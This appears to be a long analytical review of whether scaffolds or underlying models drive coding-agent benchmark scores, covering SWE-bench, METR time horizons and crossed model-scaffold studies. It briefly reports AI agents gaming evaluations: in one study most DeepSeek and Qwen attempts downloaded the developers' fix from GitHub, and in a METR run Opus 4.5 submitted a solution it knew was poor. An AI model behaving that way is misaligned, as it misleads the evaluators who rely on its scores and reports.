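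The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it stopped when a reply hit the length limit, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue. But OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Liu and Han's results don't show that complex scaffolds make up for a weak model. Their weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did best with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, on both sets of tasks. But it solved about 67% of all the tasks with that scaffold, slightly more than Claude 4 Sonnet's leaderboard score with an earlier version. The experiment tested no weaker models, so it could not detect whether complex scaffolds mainly help those.

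The rerun rates also weaken Hu and colleagues' Qwen result. OpenCode's lead fell from about 18 tasks to 8 in a sample of 300. If chance changes the outcome of a tenth of the tasks between two runs, the change in the lead has a standard error of about eight tasks, so a fall of ten is weak evidence by itself. But the lead narrowed gradually across all five models, which is harder to attribute to chance.

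Epoch AI estimates that scaffolds have a much larger effect on SWE-bench Verified scores, up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, and says the effect is bigger for weaker models. These are the largest differences among several scaffolds, so they partly reflect luck. A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can also inflate such differences. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter for the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

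Models don't necessarily perform best in their own company's scaffold. On the 53 tasks in *SWE-Serve* (2026), which involve software for running AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex, and Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Claude Code.

A scaffold can still matter a great deal when the model's context is too small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model's context to 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of a scaffold on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One version kept the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 72 tasks with the second version, up from 43 with the first, and the same changes helped three other models without further tuning. Shortening the history helped here but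 hurt on ProgramBench, so its effect appears to depend on how scarce context is.

### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding scaffold, got steadily better with new releases. They ran 35 successive releases with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The sample had the same mix of difficulty as the full set, in which reviewers expected 91% of tasks to take an engineer less than an hour.

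The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, averaging 30.5%. The 39% came from one of the earliest versions. Later releases did slightly better on the whole, but the trend could easily be due to chance (rank correlation of 0.21, p = 0.23). The average number of tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. One update increased token use by 52%, but the score stayed at 26%.

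Much of the range from 23% to 39% is noise. The two runs of a release disagreed on about 12% of tasks, which would be enough to spread the scores of 35 equally good releases over roughly 10 points. Fifty tasks are also too few to rule out a modest improvement. The ten-minute limit on each attempt may have lowered the scores of later releases, since they took more turns.

Many of the updates had little to do with fixing bugs. One of the largest changed how the program streams its input and output, and another added support for more languages. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary product development didn't make this model a better programmer, but weaker evidence about what deliberate effort could achieve. Liu and Han did a similar check with Claude Code and found that, on the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release came within one task of its results in the current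 release.

### Automated scaffold search

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold to score higher on benchmarks, while the underlying model stays fixed. In each round, the system picks agents from an archive, has them modify their own code, tests the new versions on programming tasks and adds the working ones to the archive. The archive includes more than the current best agent, because a mediocre agent can lead to a good one later. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the search raised the score on a sample of SWE-bench tasks from 20% to 50%.

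The starting scaffold was poor, which makes the gain from scaffolding look larger. Anthropic had already reported 49% on SWE-bench Verified for the same model in October 2024, using a short prompt, a shell and an editing tool. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the search seems mostly to have matched what a competent simple scaffold could already do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several successors, including Live-SWE-agent, which alters its own tools during a task.

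Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, instead started from two strong scaffolds, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA, and tried to improve on them on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks. Their system gives Claude Code a folder with the code, scores and complete run records of every scaffold tried so far. Claude Code reads what went wrong and writes new versions, which the system then tests. A typical search covers about 60 scaffolds.

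| Scaffold | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.5% | 58.0% |
| Terminus 2 | 28.3% | 62.9% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 33.7% | 74.7% |
| Found by Meta-Harness | 37.6% | 76.4% |

The search improved on Terminus-KIRA by 3.9 points with Haiku, the weaker model, and by 1.7 with Opus. This fits diminishing returns, although 1.7 points is between one and two of the 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues also used the same tasks to search for scaffolds and to score them, so part of the gain may be specific to those tasks. They did check the scaffolds for task-specific text. In a separate experiment on mathematics, they tested on new problems, and a scaffold selected with one model raised the average score of five models by 4.7 points.

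For the hand-written scaffolds in the table, the better scaffold helped the stronger model more, as on ProgramBench. Terminus-KIRA beat Terminus 2 by 5.4 points with Haiku and by 11.8 with Opus.

A search that tests dozens of scaffolds uses a lot of compute, and some of its gain could come from trying many times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) proposes comparing scaffold search with other uses of the same amount of compute, such as independent attempts at each task.

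Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested whether a scaffold found by search could replace a stronger model. They used Meta-Harness to improve scaffolds for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions, and compared the results with Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size, in the original scaffold. The smaller model scored higher overall on a single attempt, but it never scored higher on the hard questions, however many attempts it had. With 128 attempts at each hard question, it answered between 71% and 73% of them correctly at least once in the improved scaffolds, compared with 71% in the original scaffold and 78% for the larger model. It did worse than the larger model on these questions in all 40 scaffolds from one of the searches.

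The improved scaffold made some questions answerable for the first time. One question required the model to look up the film producer George Litto. The original scaffold's second search only restated the question, and in 128 attempts it never reached the right page. The improved scaffold searched for Litto by name, and the model answered correctly 122 times. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone and web apps, the improved scaffolds also helped with hard tasks, but at best they did only as well as the original scaffold with the same model doing more reasoning. None of these tasks involved software engineering, so the results may not carry over to SWE-bench.

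### SWE-bench Verified and its successors

SWE-bench Verified is now a weak measure of the best models. OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had stopped using the benchmark for its own models. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*: the leading systems had solved nearly every task they could, and nobody could rule out that the older issues were in training data. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% of the easier tasks in all three scaffolds, which leaves little room for one scaffold to outperform the others.

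Internet access can also inflate scores. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the developers' fix from GitHub, so they discarded those runs and cut the connection. A scaffold that makes browsing easier could therefore gain points without helping the model fix anything. Hu and colleagues also turned off network access for SWE-bench Pro and ProgramBench, but not all leaderboard entries come from such controlled conditions.

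SWE-bench Pro also had defects. Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, reviewed its 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480. The most common faults were errors in the grading setup and tests for behaviour that the instructions never mentioned. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained. Some failures in earlier results that looked like limits of the model or the scaffold were therefore caused by faults in the benchmark.

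Dan and colleagues also ran three open models on the corrected tasks in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another scaffold with dedicated file tools. The choice of scaffold changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. Inkling was the weakest of the three, but its larger difference is only superficial support for the idea that weaker models depend more on scaffolds. It scored worst in Pi and almost as well in mini-SWE-agent (89.9%) as in OpenCode (91.6%), so how well the scaffold suited Inkling mattered more than how elaborate the scaffold was.

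Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for scaffolds. The model's share was about nine times the scaffold's, but both were small because all three models solved most of the tasks. A wider range of models would have raised the model's share, and harder tasks might have raised the scaffold's. On a set of 51 especially hard tasks, Inkling solved 21 with the Pi scaffold and 32 with OpenCode.

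*SWE-EVO* (2025) tests agents on harder tasks, in which they must make the changes that take a project from one release to the next. GPT-5.2, which scored 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified, solved 22.9% of these tasks. Qwen3-Coder scored 14.6% with both the OpenHands and SWE-agent scaffolds, while GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 did much better with SWE-agent than with OpenHands.

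## METR's time horizons and its tests of rival scaffolds

METR, the evaluation group that tested GPT-4 agents in 2023, scores agents in hours of human work. Unlike the SWE-bench Verified score, this scale has no fixed maximum as long as METR keeps adding harder tasks. METR has also run the same models in its own scaffolds and in commercial ones, and people who think the scaffold hardly matters often cite the results.

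### How METR estimates a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster than people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. Like any agent score, a time horizon depends on both the model and the scaffold, although METR publishes it under the model's name.

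METR first times paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempt each task. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so successes in one hour and four hours give two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's value instead.

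The agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

An agent with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, close to what METR's figures imply for GPT-5, would complete about 65% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. A new scaffold that raised its success on one-hour tasks to 65%, with a matching shift at other lengths, would double its horizon. Doubling the horizon therefore corresponds to a gain of about 15 percentage points near the 50% point, which gives a rough way to compare horizons with SWE-bench scores.

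The curve describes averages, and results on individual tasks can be far from it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than the next tenfold increase, to five hours.

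### From one hour to 27

On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of some models (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The figures below are in minutes.

| Model | Original suite | New suite | 95% interval on new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
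| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the leading model in March 2025, with a time horizon of about an hour. METR's new task suite made progress look faster because it gave older models shorter horizons and newer models longer ones. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed most of the changes to the different tasks and to chance.

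Models soon became too capable for this suite to measure well, too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally, because few of the tasks were that long and the human times for many of the long ones were only guesses. By May, METR was labelling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

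METR then added harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks by November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months would be a doubling every 4.2 months, but this pace is only approximate because the two horizons were measured on different tasks.

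The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Comparing two scaffolds depends on the less reliable individual horizons.

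### Claude Code and Codex against ReAct and Triframe

Most of METR's measurements use one of two general-purpose scaffolds, a version of the simple ReAct loop or Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then takes only the highest-rated action. Sceptics thought Claude Code and Codex should do much better, given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI had put into fitting these scaffolds to their own models.

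In February 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It compared the results with the time horizons it had already measured for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

A bootstrap sample is a simulated repeat of the experiment. A program draws tasks at random from the original set, putting each one back after drawing it, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates both scaffolds' time horizons. The share of samples in which one scaffold wins shows how much the result depends on the tasks that happened to be in the set. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, which is practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but falls well short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

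A larger token budget barely changed Opus 4.5's preliminary time horizon in Claude Code. The model's score was still rising as it approached the original limit of 8 million tokens per attempt, so more tokens might have helped. METR therefore repeated the measurement with 32 million.

METR names other limitations. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for coding, might have used Codex better than GPT-5 did, though METR doubted that it would more than double the horizon. The code connecting the two commercial scaffolds to METR's tasks was still rough, and extra instructions not to give up early might have helped moderately. Both scaffolds also usually have a person checking in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code submitted its solution even though it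 had discovered, at the last step of its plan, that the solution was poor.

An earlier result partly addresses the concern about GPT-5-Codex. In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI coding model, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual scaffold but less than an hour in Codex. The gap is uncertain because METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks for both. If the estimates are even roughly right, the choice of scaffold changed the model's horizon by a factor of more than two and a half, equal to about five months of progress at the rate of November 2026. METR suspected that Codex suited different ways of working.

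Preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. This is an interaction, meaning that part of the score depends on how well the model and scaffold suit each other. METR normally chooses a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks, so Claude Code and Codex were probably compared with scaffolds that already suited the models. They did not outperform those scaffolds, which is good evidence that a company's own scaffold has no large advantage on tasks like these, but little evidence of how much a poorly matched scaffold would lower a model's score.

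### Why the test could miss a real difference

The bootstrap percentages show which scaffold was ahead and how consistently, but not by how much. METR (2026) says that the error bars on a single time horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and those on comparisons between models are a bit smaller.

If the 95% interval for the ratio of Claude Code's horizon to ReAct's ran to a factor of 1.6 each way, a tie in the bootstrap would be compatible with either scaffold having a horizon 60% longer than the other's. With the β of 0.6 used earlier, a 60% longer horizon corresponds to a success rate about 10 percentage points higher on tasks near the 50% mark. It also equals about two and a half months of progress at the latest rate. Many developers would care about a difference of that size, and the test could easily have missed it.

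When METR changed its evaluation software, comparing scores task by task revealed differences that were not clear from the time horizons. METR ran five models on the original tasks in both its older system, Vivaria, and the replacement, Inspect. The two systems used somewhat different scaffolds. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, with heavily overlapping intervals. But in the task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, which METR took as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. On the newer task suite, each model's horizons in the two systems differed by only a few minutes.

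To show that two scaffolds perform equally well, researchers must choose the largest difference they would ignore and show that the whole interval around the measured difference falls within that limit. Liu and Han did this for most of their comparisons on SWE-bench Verified. METR's February test supports the weaker conclusion that neither commercial scaffold had an obvious advantage.

### OpenAI's training against METR's engineering

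METR (2024) compared scaffolding with further training more directly. If a little extra work could make a model much more capable, a safety evaluator who tested the model without that work would underestimate the danger. METR therefore measured how much scaffolding and further training each improved GPT-4's performance on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, which ranged from repairing a server to answering questions that required web searches.

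METR measured how much GPT-4 gained from OpenAI's post-training, the training that follows pretraining. In METR's basic scaffold, which had only a short prompt and the ability to run commands and Python code, the pretrained network completed 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release of GPT-4 completed 30%. METR reports the gain as 26 percentage points, presumably from unrounded scores. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced a gain of about the same size.

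The other was METR's own agent engineering. METR adopted OpenAI's format for calling tools, then added a browser, file editing, image input and better prompts. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant.

This is fairly strong evidence that post-training mattered more than scaffolding for GPT-4, but the ratio of 26 to 8 exaggerates the contrast. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw network, which hadn't learned to follow instructions, so better prompting might have narrowed the gap. The 8-point gain is also uncertain, because each score had an error of about 6 points either way. If those errors were independent, the gain could have been between roughly zero and 16 points. Part of the gain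 also came from extra inference compute and a model that METR had trained for the purpose, rather than from ordinary software.

METR also ran a 2023 release of AutoGPT and LangChain's version of ReAct with the same model, and both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold. This supports the suspicion that AutoGPT's design held GPT-4 back. METR concluded that it is easy to make an agent worse by accident. A bad scaffold can apparently reduce performance a lot, even where a good one adds little.

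The comparison between the 5% and the 30% matters most for forecasts based on training compute. Both scores came from the same pretraining run, which probably took most of GPT-4's training compute, so the improvement took only a small fraction of the total. The size of the pretraining run was a poor predictor of how well the model worked in an agent, as it was for the small PaLM models that Yao and colleagues trained to use ReAct.

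### Waiting for a better model

Some people who follow these evaluations conclude from METR's results that a team wanting a better agent should wait six months for a better model instead of working on its scaffold. METR worked hard on its scaffolds and gained little, while OpenAI gained a lot from further training. Supporters of this view also note that companies advertise benchmark scores when they release models, but the companies behind Claude Code and the code editor Cursor rarely do so for those products.

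If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months. To match that growth, a scaffold would have to raise an agent's success rate from 50% to about 73% on tasks at the edge of its ability. With the older doubling time of seven months, raising it to 63% would be enough. Only the smaller gain, 13 percentage points, is within the range that fuller scaffolds gave Claude models on SWE-bench, and the newest of those models gained less.

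A participant in the discussion of an essay, *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, takes the opposite view. An overhang here is ability that existing models have but nobody has yet drawn out. The participant claims that Claude Code and Cursor do much better than models specially trained for coding, mainly because of their scaffolds. The participant also argues that METR isn't in the business of building coding agents, so its modest gains are weak evidence of what specialists can achieve. The February test is evidence against this, since two products built by specialists did no better than METR's scaffolds.

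A more persuasive reply is that METR's tasks leave little for a scaffold to do, because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. Running a simulated vending machine business or organising an event requires keeping track of vague goals over a long period, and agents have made mistakes on such jobs that are much rarer in Claude Code. But Claude Code's users also benefit from the models' extra training on coding, so we can't tell from their experience how much of the difference comes from the scaffold.

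The 26-point gain is also a poor estimate of what a team gets by waiting for the next model, because it is measured from a raw pretrained network, which nobody would have chosen to run an agent on. A fair test would start from a released model in a working scaffold, then compare several months of scaffold work with switching to the next release. Waiting is cheap for the team only because somebody else pays for the training. A team that improves its scaffold can still switch models later, although some of its work may then be redundant.

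### What rises along with the horizon

Changes in METR's scaffolds could have produced some of the trend. Most of the early measurements used a single METR scaffold, with small changes for the reasoning models o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Later measurements used whichever scaffold METR thought suited the model.

The reruns in Inspect make scaffolds an unlikely explanation for most of the trend. On the original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in Vivaria and 59 in Inspect, so the newer software hardly helped the old model. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later, reached about four and a half hours in either system. The gap between the two models is far larger than the gap between the two systems, which is some of the best evidence in METR's data that the model matters.

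It is harder to determine why the newer models did better. One possible reason is that they can use more inference compute. METR's GPT-4 agents in the 2024 study had stopped improving by the time they reached 500,000 tokens per task, whereas GPT-5.1-Codex-Max kept improving up to about 5 million. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the ways of counting tokens differ. Still, part of the rise in horizons probably comes from models that can work longer on a problem without getting stuck, and each attempt may then use much more computation. Newer models can also take in more text at once, which avoids some of the losses caused by shortening the history.

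Training for agent work has grown as well. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forecasting essay from 2026, links the faster trend to the growing share of compute that companies spend on reinforcement learning. By its figures, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. The essay predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up too large a share of compute to keep growing so much faster than the total. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year, so the pace hadn't slowed by November 2026.

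The tasks on which models lag fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation, and its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks may simply be harder for AI, though, and the results don't show whether more training of the same kind would help.

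Separating the causes would require comparing models that differ in only one respect, such as two versions of one pretrained network with different amounts of reinforcement learning, in the same scaffold and with the same token budget. Mostly, only developers can run this comparison. For the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that the measured capabilities were consistent with trends in "effective training compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. METR didn't verify this. Even if it is correct, effective training compute combines gains from larger training runs with gains from better training methods, and anyone forecasting from the compute needed to train one model has to separate the two.

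## Experiments that cross several models with several scaffolds

METR ran Claude Code and Codex only with models from the companies that made them, so its results can't show how either scaffold would do with another company's model. In a crossed experiment, researchers run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, so they can measure the effect of changing only the model or only the scaffold. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026. They disagree about whether the model or the scaffold matters more, largely because they compared different models and scaffolds.

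### Splitting the variation in scores

Wang and colleagues set out the usual calculation. They write the average score of model m in scaffold h on run r as

y(m, h, r) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, r)

μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α(m) is model m's average over all scaffolds minus μ, and the scaffold effect β(h) is scaffold h's average over all models minus μ. The sum μ + α(m) + β(h) is the score one would expect if a model's advantage were the same on every scaffold. The interaction γ(m, h) is the pair's actual average minus that expected score, so it is positive when a model and a scaffold work unusually well together. The noise term ε is the score of a single run minus the average for its pair.

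If every model runs in every scaffold equally often, the squares of these four terms, summed over all runs, add up exactly to the total variation, so each term accounts for a share of it.

Wang and colleagues tested five open models, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. They ran each combination three times, for 8,025 attempts in total. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and noise for 18%.

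The shares differed a lot by type of task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, scaffold and interaction accounted for 40%. On the clinical data jobs, which agents rarely completed, noise accounted for 40% and the model for 36%. With only one run of each model-scaffold pair, most of that noise would have appeared as interaction.

Much of the scaffold's effect came from whether the agent submitted an answer at all. Wang and colleagues checked this on the patient histories and a set of clinical calculations. On questions that a model answered in all five scaffolds, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points between scaffolds, but the proportion of questions it answered differed by up to 54 points. For example, Qwen3.6-35B running in the ZeroClaw scaffold hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations.

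### Five models in four scaffolds

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models with each of four scaffolds on three benchmarks. The scaffolds were OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness (DSH), Pi (which gives the model only four basic tools), and a coding agent the researchers assembled from the openJiuwen framework. One benchmark was Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, each with an eight-hour limit. The table shows how many of 63 tasks each model-scaffold pair solved.

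| | OpenHands | DSH | Pi | openJiuwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 25.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | 24.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | 10.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Average | 20.4 | 19.8 | 17.6 | 21.8 | 19.9 |

The model accounts for 88% of the variation in Li and colleagues' scores, the scaffold for 2%, and interaction and noise for the remaining 10%. Li and colleagues don't report these shares, but they can be calculated from the 20 scores. The squared distances of the scores from the overall average of 19.9 tasks add up to 2,652. The five model averages differ from 19.9 by 5.85, 14.1, 4.85, −9.15 and −15.65 tasks. The squares of these differences add up to 585.2, and multiplying by four, because each model has four scores, gives 2,341. The same calculation for the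 scaffold averages, with five scores each, gives 46. This leaves 265 for interaction and noise.

Kimi K3 in openJiuwen is an example of an interaction between model and scaffold. Kimi K3 averages 9.15 tasks below the overall average, and openJiuwen averages 1.9 above it. If these two effects simply added up, the pair would solve about 12.7 tasks, but it solved 18.

The experiment can't separate the interaction between model and scaffold from noise, because each pair's score counts only one run per task. Liu and Han found that rerunning hard SWE-bench tasks changed 13% of outcomes. At that rate, noise would account for roughly a fifth of the remaining 10%, though the share could be higher because these tasks are longer.

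Most of the model's 88% share comes from two weak performers, Kimi and DeepSeek. Without them, the model's share falls to 48%, the scaffold's rises to 11%, and interaction and noise make up 41%.

The choice of benchmark matters just as much. On ALE-CLI, a set of 99 professional tasks with partial credit, the same five models and four scaffolds were tested. The model accounted for 33% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 36% and other factors for 31%. The scaffold's share was only 2% on Terminal-Bench 4. It was larger on ALE-CLI because the models scored closer together. Their averages spanned 9 points there, compared with 47 on Terminal-Bench 4, where Kimi and DeepSeek fell far behind. The scaffolds' averages spanned about the same range on both benchmarks, 8 points on ALE-CLI and 7 on Terminal-Bench 4.

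Shares from experiments with different models, scaffolds or tasks therefore aren't directly comparable.

### When the ranking of models reverses

On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by five tasks in the OpenHands scaffold but lost by 19 in Pi. If reruns changed 13% of outcomes, the standard error of that 24-task swing would be about four tasks, so we can be confident that the scaffold changed the gap between the two models. We can be less confident that Claude is the better model in OpenHands, because its five-task lead has a standard error of about three.

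In *PolyWorkBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in four scaffolds on 67 office tasks that mix several languages, and found a similar reversal. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first in Claude Code, with a score of 0.923, but sixth in Codex, with 0.698. GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four scaffolds. Each score is the best of up to three runs, which favours model-scaffold pairs whose results vary a lot, but the gap of 0.225 between Opus's two scores is too large for that to be the main cause.

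Li and colleagues read run records that help explain such differences. They examined 192 cases in which an agent on Terminal-Bench 4 received a sign that something had failed. In 180 of them, the model itself started the response, usually by diagnosing the fault or writing a specific fix. The outcome often depended on whether the scaffold had reported the failure in a form the model could use.

Kimi K3 tended to call OpenHands' file editor without supplying the text to write. OpenHands ends a run when the same failing action repeats, and this rule stopped 48 Kimi runs across the three benchmarks. Kimi avoided the problem in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. Pi's shell has no default time limit, so a command that never finishes holds up the run until the task runs out of time. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on more than half of its shell commands in Pi, and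 did better with Pi than with any other scaffold on two of the three benchmarks.

In one task, for example, Kimi had to move some text in an image. In both scaffolds, its script left the image editor waiting for further input. In Pi, the command hung until the 40-minute deadline and the run scored zero. In openJiuwen, the shell reported a timeout after five minutes. Kimi then worked out that its script lacked a command to quit the editor, found the finished image already on disk, checked it and passed.

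Errors from the company serving the model explain some of Kimi's results. They cut off 25 of its 62 runs in Pi on Terminal-Bench 4, and these runs counted as failures. openJiuwen was better at resuming interrupted work, which is an advantage in a scaffold but has little to do with how well the scaffold suits how Kimi works.

The effect of a single scaffold component can also depend on the model. Wang and colleagues built a scaffold with parts they could switch off. Removing its planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on hospital web tasks by 18 points but left Qwen3.6-35B's unchanged. GPT-OSS-120B's median run also fell from 176.5 turns to 63 without the tool, so planning seems to have kept it working for longer.

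Noise can make the best scaffold differ from model to model even when there is no real interaction between model and scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which crossed ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, checks for this by choosing scaffolds on some of the data and testing the choices on the rest. In all 20 repetitions, choosing a scaffold separately for each model produced a greater number of fully correct results than choosing one for all ten. Noise in the first part of the data wouldn't carry over to the second, so at least some of the interaction is real.

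### Larger effects from the model

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could speed up software made of many small services that communicate over a network. They deliberately slowed down seven such systems, producing 65 tasks, and scored agents by how much of the lost speed they recovered. They crossed three models with three scaffolds and ran everything three times.

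| | OpenCode | OpenHands | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 40.2 | 42.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 31.8 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4 | 29.8 | 23.4 |

Averaged over scaffolds, GLM beat DeepSeek by 12.7 points. The largest difference between two scaffolds, averaged over models, was 3.3 points, and none of the scaffold differences was statistically significant. The model accounts for 79% of the variation, but most of that share again depends on one model, DeepSeek. Without it, the model's share drops to 28% and the scaffold's rises to 35%.

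The same study also found evidence that scaffolds matter, and it is stronger than the main comparison's evidence that they don't. The most common failure was a correct change that didn't make the system faster because the agent had misjudged where the time was going. When the researchers gave Qwen in Claude Code a tool for measuring where a system spends its time, its score rose from 39.4 to 47.7. On one hotel-booking task, Qwen had scored zero on two of its three earlier attempts after wrongly blaming the slowness on excessive messages between services. With the tool, it found that the real cause was access to a shared database, and it scored 88.8.

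The gain of 8.3 points comes from a single run with the tool, although the three runs without it all scored between 37.9 and 40.2. The gain is more than twice the largest average difference between the ordinary scaffolds. None of those scaffolds included such a tool, so comparing them couldn't show how much one would help. Comparing only similar scaffolds makes the choice of scaffold look unimportant, and the same applies to models.

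On AI research tasks, the scaffold seems to affect reliability more than peak performance. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 tasks, such as training a model or speeding up GPU code, with 2 to 12 hours for each. All seven models ran in Claude Code and attempted each task three times. The best and worst models differed by 0.237 in average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, but by 0.122 when only the best of the three runs counted.

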